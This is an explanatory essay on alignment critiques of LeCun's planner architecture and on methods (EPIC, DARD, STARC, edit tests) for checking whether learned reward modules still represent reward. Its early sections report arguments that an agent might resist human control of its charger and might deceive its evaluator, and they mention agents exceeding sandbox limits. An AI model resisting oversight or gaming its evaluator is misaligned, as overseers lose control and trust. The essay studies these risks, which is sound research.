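Freezing the intrinsic terms leaves most of the routes open. The critic is a stored value. The agent also has a reactive mode, in which a policy network picks actions without using the cost or the world model. LeCun suggests training this network to copy the planner's results, which he calls "compiling" a skill. A compiled skill loses the robustness that he gives as a reason for having an objective, at least until the agent plans again. The configurator is another route, because a fixed term has no influence if the configurator sets its weight to zero. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) describes changes in the critic as modeling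 the influence of culture, norms and other people. On that account, much of what people want from the agent would be in the critic, which training can change.

Byrnes accepts that LeCun's design might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone works out what the fixed cost should contain. LeCun's examples of what it could contain include hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes argues that an agent built to avoid a low battery has a reason to stop people from controlling its charger, and that many useful goals would create similar motives. Humans have these drives and are often kind, but he attributes their kindness to other innate drives that nobody knows how to write down.

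He also describes a problem that would remain even if the cost were right. The critic has to evaluate plans unlike any it was trained on, and the planner searches for the plans the critic rates highest. This makes the stored-value problem harder, because the critic's values would be wrong for new situations as well as out of date for old ones.

One could reply on LeCun's behalf that a position paper can leave such details for later. Byrnes answers that the motives of a new kind of intelligent agent aren't a detail, and that researchers should settle them before going further. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might address Byrnes's objections.

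LeCun has not changed his view. In a Paris talk partly transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design", and contrasted them with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss LeCun's idea of an intelligent machine, in which one component checks whether a proposed answer is good and another searches for the best answer. LeCun expects people to remain the "boss" of such systems even when the systems are better at solving problems. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports his reaction to recent incidents in which AI agents exceeded their intended limits, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments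 meant to contain the agents.

That is a reasonable defense of better engineering, but it doesn't answer Byrnes. LeCun also said that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked. If so, the request didn't rule out something they didn't want, and a fixed cost could have the same gap. The incidents also don't test his own design, since he regards today's language models as a different kind of system.

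Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objects to the arrangement itself. He argues that if an agent searches for plans that an evaluator rates highly, its goal is high ratings, not what the evaluator is supposed to rate. If the evaluator estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, a plan that makes it overestimate the number serves the agent as well as one that produces diamonds. Turner would prefer an agent that cares about diamonds directly and plans how to produce them.

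The best reply is that an agent with no behavior to copy and no safe way to learn by trial and error has no alternative to comparing plans in a model, and it needs some way of scoring them. This can work very well in a game such as Go, where the rules define the final score exactly. In the breadth-first experiment, the agent played worse when it searched more freely for high values, which is a small example of the danger Turner describes. The experiment also shows a tradeoff for anyone who wants an editable agent, because a strong prior keeps the search away from plans that the evaluator misjudges but also from plans that an edit has made better.

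In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues warn that a trained network might itself carry out a search, with an objective that differs from the one used to train it. In an agent with a reward module, that search could be unlabeled inside the policy network or the transition model. Editing the module would then change the agent's official objective but not the objective of the learned search. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that building in an explicit planner could partly address this problem, because the network would have less need to learn a search of its own.

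Learned search does seem to occur. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a Sokoban agent that has no built-in planner or reward module. In some of the test levels, the obvious first move is to push a nearby box onto its target, but this blocks a corridor the agent needs later. When the agent was given extra computation steps before moving, its internal plan grew backwards from the end of the corridor until it took account of the blockage. This agent had to learn any search it used, so the result doesn't show that an agent with an explicit planner would learn a second one. But Hamrick and colleagues used the same type of recurrent network as the transition model of their Sokoban agent, which did have an explicit planner, and nobody has reported checking whether that network also learned to plan.

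## How can one test whether a reward module still represents reward?

The prediction, transfer and editing tests all need a task, such as a game or a simulated robot, where researchers can calculate the true reward for any move. Good tools exist for testing prediction and transfer, but hardly anyone has tried the editing test on a jointly trained planner.

### Why raw error misleads

One prediction test is to measure the mean squared error between the module's output and the true reward. This works for MuZero, whose reward output is trained on observed rewards. But a module trained only through actions can score badly even if it has learned the right reward, because its output may be on a different scale or include a shaping term.

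This example has three states and a discount factor of 0.5, and the agent can move from any state to any state, including the one it is in. The true reward is 1 for any move that ends in state 3 and 0 otherwise. The module outputs twice the true reward, plus potential-based shaping with potentials of 0, 2 and 4 for states 1, 2 and 3. Each cell lists the values for moves to states 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

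| | True reward | Module's output | True reward, canonical | Module's output, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 4 | −1/3, −1/3, 2/3 | −2/3, −2/3, 4/3 |
| From state 2 | 0, 0, 1 | −2, −1, 2 | −1/3, −1/3, 2/3 | −2/3, −2/3, 4/3 |
| From state 3 | 0, 0, 1 | −4, −3, 0 | −1/3, −1/3, 2/3 | −2/3, −2/3, 4/3 |

Any planner that maximizes the module's output acts optimally, yet the module's mean squared error is 4.7. A module that outputs 0 for every move has an error of 0.33. One that leads the agent away from the goal by outputting −0.01 for moves to state 3 has an error of 0.34.

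### EPIC, DARD and STARC

The last two columns of the table come from EPIC, a distance between reward functions that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It takes four steps:

1. **Choose the moves.** Pick a distribution of states, a distribution of actions, and a "coverage" distribution of moves on which to compare the rewards.
2. **Remove the shaping.** Replace each reward by its canonical form, where $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states and $A$ is a random action:
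$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$
3. **Correlate.** Compute the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over the coverage distribution, which removes differences of scale.
4. **Convert to a distance.** The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

The averages in step 2 estimate the potentials. In the example, the module's output averages −7/3 over moves that start in state 3 and −1/3 over all nine moves. The canonical value for staying in state 3 is 0 − 7/6 + 7/3 + 1/6 = 4/3. For every move, the module's canonical value is twice the true reward's, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. Without step 2, the correlation would be 0.7 and the distance 0.39.

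Step 2 averages over all pairs of states, including moves that can't happen. Suppose no action leads from state 1 to state 3, and another module outputs the correct reward for the eight possible moves but 10 for the impossible one. The error can't affect behavior, but with all states weighted equally, the EPIC distance is 0.56, even if step 3 compares only the possible moves.

To avoid such moves, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) proposed DARD in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. DARD draws the next states from a transition model, so the first two averages use only possible moves. The last average still pairs a state that can follow $s$ with one that can follow $s'$, and there may be no single move between them. In the example, DARD reduces the distance to 0.34 if the agent chooses each of its possible moves with equal probability.

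Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that treat this module as correct. One version picks any fixed policy $\pi$, computes its value function $V^\pi$ under each reward, and uses

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is a real next state. It then divides each result by its overall size and measures the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues proved that this distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance also guarantees that optimizing one reward loses little of the other, relative to the range of returns available. EPIC's guarantee is relative to the size of the reward numbers, which can be large even when the choice of policy hardly affects the return.

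On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this version's distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the true reward lost by optimizing the wrong reward function, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

A STARC distance is valid only for the transitions used to compute it. The shaped corridor rewards from the section on identifiability are at distance zero from the true ones, but not after the controls are swapped. EPIC is better for predicting whether a reward will still work after arbitrary changes to the environment, provided the module's outputs for unfamiliar moves are meaningful, which is often not the case for learned modules. Wulfe and colleagues found that, in a simulated robot arm task, a reward learned from preferences had a slightly smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than one fitted to reward labels (0.165 against 0.182), even though the policy trained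 on it earned 33 and the policy trained on the other earned 82. DARD correctly ranked the reward fitted to labels as closer to the true one.

### Testing a module that reads latent states

MuZero's reward output reads a latent state and an action, but researchers can treat it as an ordinary function of the real state by encoding the state first: $\hat R(s,a) = \hat r(h(s),a)$. The prediction test then has four steps:

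1. Record moves in the simulator, using a mixture of skilled and random behavior.
2. Encode each state and record the module's output alongside the true reward.
3. Fit one value function to the outputs and another to the true rewards, both for the same fixed policy.
4. Apply the STARC formula to both and compute the distance.

STARC suits these modules better than EPIC does. A shaped reward that depends only on the state and action includes the expected potential of the next state, which EPIC doesn't fully remove. Value iteration networks are simpler to test if their reward depends only on the cell entered. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that step 2 of EPIC only subtracts a constant from such rewards, so a plain correlation with the true reward is enough. This test requires checking the sign of the kernel first, because a reward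 map with its sign reversed would look like the worst possible reward.

The transitions should come from the environment, not from the agent. In the swapped-destination example, evaluating the agent's rewards with its own transitions would let the two errors cancel and give a distance of zero. Wulfe and colleagues saw a milder problem with a separately learned transition model, which made some rewards look closer to the true reward than they were.

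The test should also cover predicted latent states, with a separate distance for each number of predicted steps. If the distance is small for encoded states but grows with each predicted step, this suggests that the error comes from the transitions, as noted earlier for MuZero.

The main limit on a pass is that it applies only to the kinds of moves in the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze task. It equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random behavior, 0.00005 on expert behavior and 0.397 on a mixture of the two. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for those trained on the true reward. A pass also doesn't show that the agent's actions depend on the module.

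No particular distance is a natural pass mark. When Skalse and colleagues estimated distances from samples in a robot arm task, they got 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, although its real distance was 0. They got 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reversed reward. Testers should therefore measure the distances of a shaped copy and a random reward in the same way, and see which one the module's distance is closer to. The module fails if it is no closer to the true reward than a random reward is.

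### Testing transfer

In the transfer test, the module's outputs go to a planner that shares no learned parts with the agent:

1. Copy the module's outputs into a table, or call the module from the simulator after every move.
2. Plan with exact value iteration on the true transitions. If the task is too large, train a new policy from scratch.
3. Score the resulting behavior by the true reward, with random behavior as 0 and the same planner using the true reward as 100.
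4. Repeat in a changed environment, for example with the walls moved.

Using the true transitions keeps errors in the agent's model from affecting the result. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) shows that such errors can matter even when the reward is fixed. After the environment's dynamics changed, its world model, which had a frozen encoder and reward module, sometimes predicted a higher return for the worse of two plans. Updating only the transition model corrected the ranking.

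The transfer test can catch a reward that works only with the planner or policy trained alongside it. Shah and colleagues' experiment showed that accuracy on actions can't detect this problem. Gleave and colleagues found the same pattern in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and a policy against each other. In the maze, the policies trained alongside two such rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the same two rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

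A low score doesn't always mean that something is wrong with the module. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* reports that in Breakout, a policy trained on the game's own reward scored 360, while one trained on a learned reward, fitted separately to the game's reward, scored 142. Joint training can't explain this gap, so a jointly trained module that scored 142 in the same test would be no worse than a separately trained one.

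A module can also pass the test by luck. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the module ranks them A, C, B. Every planner that can reach A behaves perfectly, and the error appears only if A becomes unreachable. Gleave and colleagues use this case to argue that behavior in one environment is weak evidence about a reward. The new planner should also have different limits from the agent's planner. If both look only a few steps ahead, a reward that compensates for the short lookahead will pass.

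### Testing edits

The editing test compares the edited agent with a reference agent that uses the same design but was trained on the task with its reward changed in the same way. An exact planner with the changed reward can serve as a second reference. If $J$ is the average return under the changed reward, a simple score is

$$\frac{J(\text{edited}) - J(\text{unedited})}{J(\text{reference}) - J(\text{unedited})}.$$

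A score of 1 means the edit worked as well as retraining, 0 means it gained nothing, and a negative score means it made the agent worse by the new standard. The score is undefined if the reference agent gains nothing over the unedited one, so the edit has to change what the best behavior is. The tester should also compare actions in states where the best action has changed. In the earlier junction example, the score would be 0 even though the edit changed the agent's behavior.

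Different edits can expose different faults:

- **Erase the goal.** If the agent still goes there, its stored values, policy prior or final layers may be bypassing the module, or the reward may be shaped so that the entry was already near zero.
- **Move the goal.** The agent needs correct transitions to find the new place, so this edit can reveal errors that the old route didn't.
- **Reverse the sign.** A module with a reversed map and kernel will pass this edit but fail one that adds a positive reward.
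- **Add a reward somewhere the agent rarely goes.** Models are least accurate there, and the prior seldom lets the search look.

The tester should try each edit both by overwriting the module's output and by adding to it, since shaped rewards respond correctly only to additions. Some edits should lie beyond the planner's lookahead. If an edit fails, the tester can flatten the policy prior or recompute the stored values and try again, which shows whether the module is at fault or the prior or stored values are bypassing it.

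A value iteration network is easy to edit because the "reward image" that Tamar and colleagues feed into the planner has a cell for every place. An agent like MuZero has no such map, so the tester could train a small classifier to recognize the chosen situation from the latent state, then add the new reward whenever it does. The classifier has to work on predicted latent states as well as encoded ones, or the edit will disappear partway through a plan. A related problem appears in research on language models. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) discusses a network trained on the board game Othello, where editing the internal record of the board in one layer worked less well than editing it in several, because information from earlier moves stayed unedited and reached the later layers.

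Passing these edits wouldn't guarantee that others work. For example, an edit could work in one corner of a map but fail in another where the transitions are wrong.

### What published experiments come closest?

No published experiment appears to have edited the reward map or reward output of a jointly trained planner and compared the result with an agent given the changed reward. The closest work changes the task's reward and lets the agent learn about the change in one small area.

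Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) introduced this setup in *The LoCA Regret*. An agent first learns a task with two end points, worth 4 and 2. The reward at the first end point then drops to 1, and the agent trains only in a small zone around that point, which it can't leave. A good planner should now head for the second end point from almost everywhere else, without revisiting those places. LoCA regret is roughly the number of further training steps the agent spends failing before it does so. Ideal planning scores 0. On a version of Mountain Car, MuZero scored 2,240 at its best setting, compared with 7,300 for a standard method without a model.

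MuZero's behavior didn't fully follow the new reward, but that result doesn't show whether its reward output had learned the change. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) also plotted predicted rewards. They tested DreamerV2 and PlaNet, an earlier agent that plans with a learned world model, on a robot arm task with two targets. Neither agent adapted. When DreamerV2 kept its old data, its predicted reward for the changed target stayed too high. When the researchers replaced the old data with data from random behavior at the start of each phase, the prediction for that target became correct, but the predictions everywhere else became wrong.

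*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) fixed both problems by deleting only the old data from near the change. DreamerV2's reward predictions then became accurate across the relevant states, and both agents reached close to optimal performance. This suggests that these agents follow their reward modules once the modules are right. But the agents kept training throughout, so the result doesn't show what an edit alone would do. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), the ordinary versions of PlaNet and Dreamer again failed to adapt.

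An agent with an accurate reward model can still fail to adapt if its values aren't updated to match. Wan and colleagues also tested agents that store a separate number for every state of a grid world. One updated the value of a random state at each step and adapted fully. An otherwise identical agent updated only the value of its current state, so values outside the small zone never changed, and it mostly moved back and forth without reaching either end point. The researchers think this partly explains MuZero's failure.

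Researchers have also edited plans directly. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes attempts to steer a Sokoban agent onto a longer route by adding its internal representation of "never step here" to squares on the shorter one at every time step. These edits test whether a plan controls behavior, but they bypass the step from reward to plan, which the editing test is meant to examine.

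### Reading a learned reward

If a module fails these tests, interpretability methods can help explain how it is wrong. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* describes three such methods. Gradient maps show which pixels affect the output, occlusion maps show how the output changes when part of the image is blurred, and hand-made inputs test a specific guess about the module's behavior.

In one grid world, the agent earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal block. Gradient maps suggested that the learned reward mostly used the image after the move, so the researchers guessed that it depended on whether a goal block was still visible. They confirmed this with hand-made images. When they deleted the goal block, the output was close to 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal. When the agent covered one of two goal blocks, the output was close to 0.

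The maps can't show whether such a fault matters. Policies trained on this reward did almost as well as those trained on the true one, even in a world with two goals. In the game Seaquest, the learned reward relied mainly on the score display, and its output became noisy when the researchers removed the display. A policy trained on the noisy output still scored 540, compared with 712 when the display was present.

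One reason is that these methods treat every change in output as important, including shaping. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore simplify a reward before plotting it. They search for the potential that makes the shaped reward as sparse or as smooth as possible:

$$\min_\Phi\ \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\,\big|$$

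In the three-state example, this turns the module's outputs into 2 for moves to state 3 and 0 for all others, which are easy to read. In their grid worlds, the method recovered simple rewards from heavily shaped ones. Rewards learned from preferences or demonstrations stayed noisy, and the researchers took the noise to be real error because shaping couldn't remove it. The method needs only the module's outputs, so it would work on a planner's reward module without changes. It assumes the reward depends on both the current and the next state, so for a module that reads only one latent state and an action, the tester would have to supply the next state from the simulator.

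A newer approach makes the module readable from the start. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, make the predicted reward depend only on symbolic parts of the latent state. A user can then supply a new reward function over the same symbols, and the agent adapts without further experience of the environment. This would also settle where to make an edit, provided the symbols keep their meanings.

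### Order and controls

The prediction test should come first because it takes little compute and shows where the module is wrong. The simplified plots belong at this stage because they suggest which states to sample more heavily. The transfer test comes next, and the editing test comes last because it requires training a new reference agent for each changed reward. If people plan to edit the module, they should run the later tests even if it fails an early one, because a module can fail the prediction test and still respond correctly to edits.

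Three controls make the results much easier to interpret:

- **Several seeds.** Joint training can reach different solutions from different starting weights. The tester should report each run, because an average could hide a few reversed maps among good ones.
- **An untrained module.** A module with random weights, in the same trained agent, shows what score the test gives to a reward with no information in it. If the agent still performs well with this module in place, its success isn't evidence about the trained one.
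- **A separately trained module.** This has the same architecture and data but learns only from observed rewards, on a frozen copy of the encoder. If it does as badly as the jointly trained module, the data, the encoder or the module's size is the likelier cause. A second copy with its own encoder can show whether joint training damaged the latent states instead.
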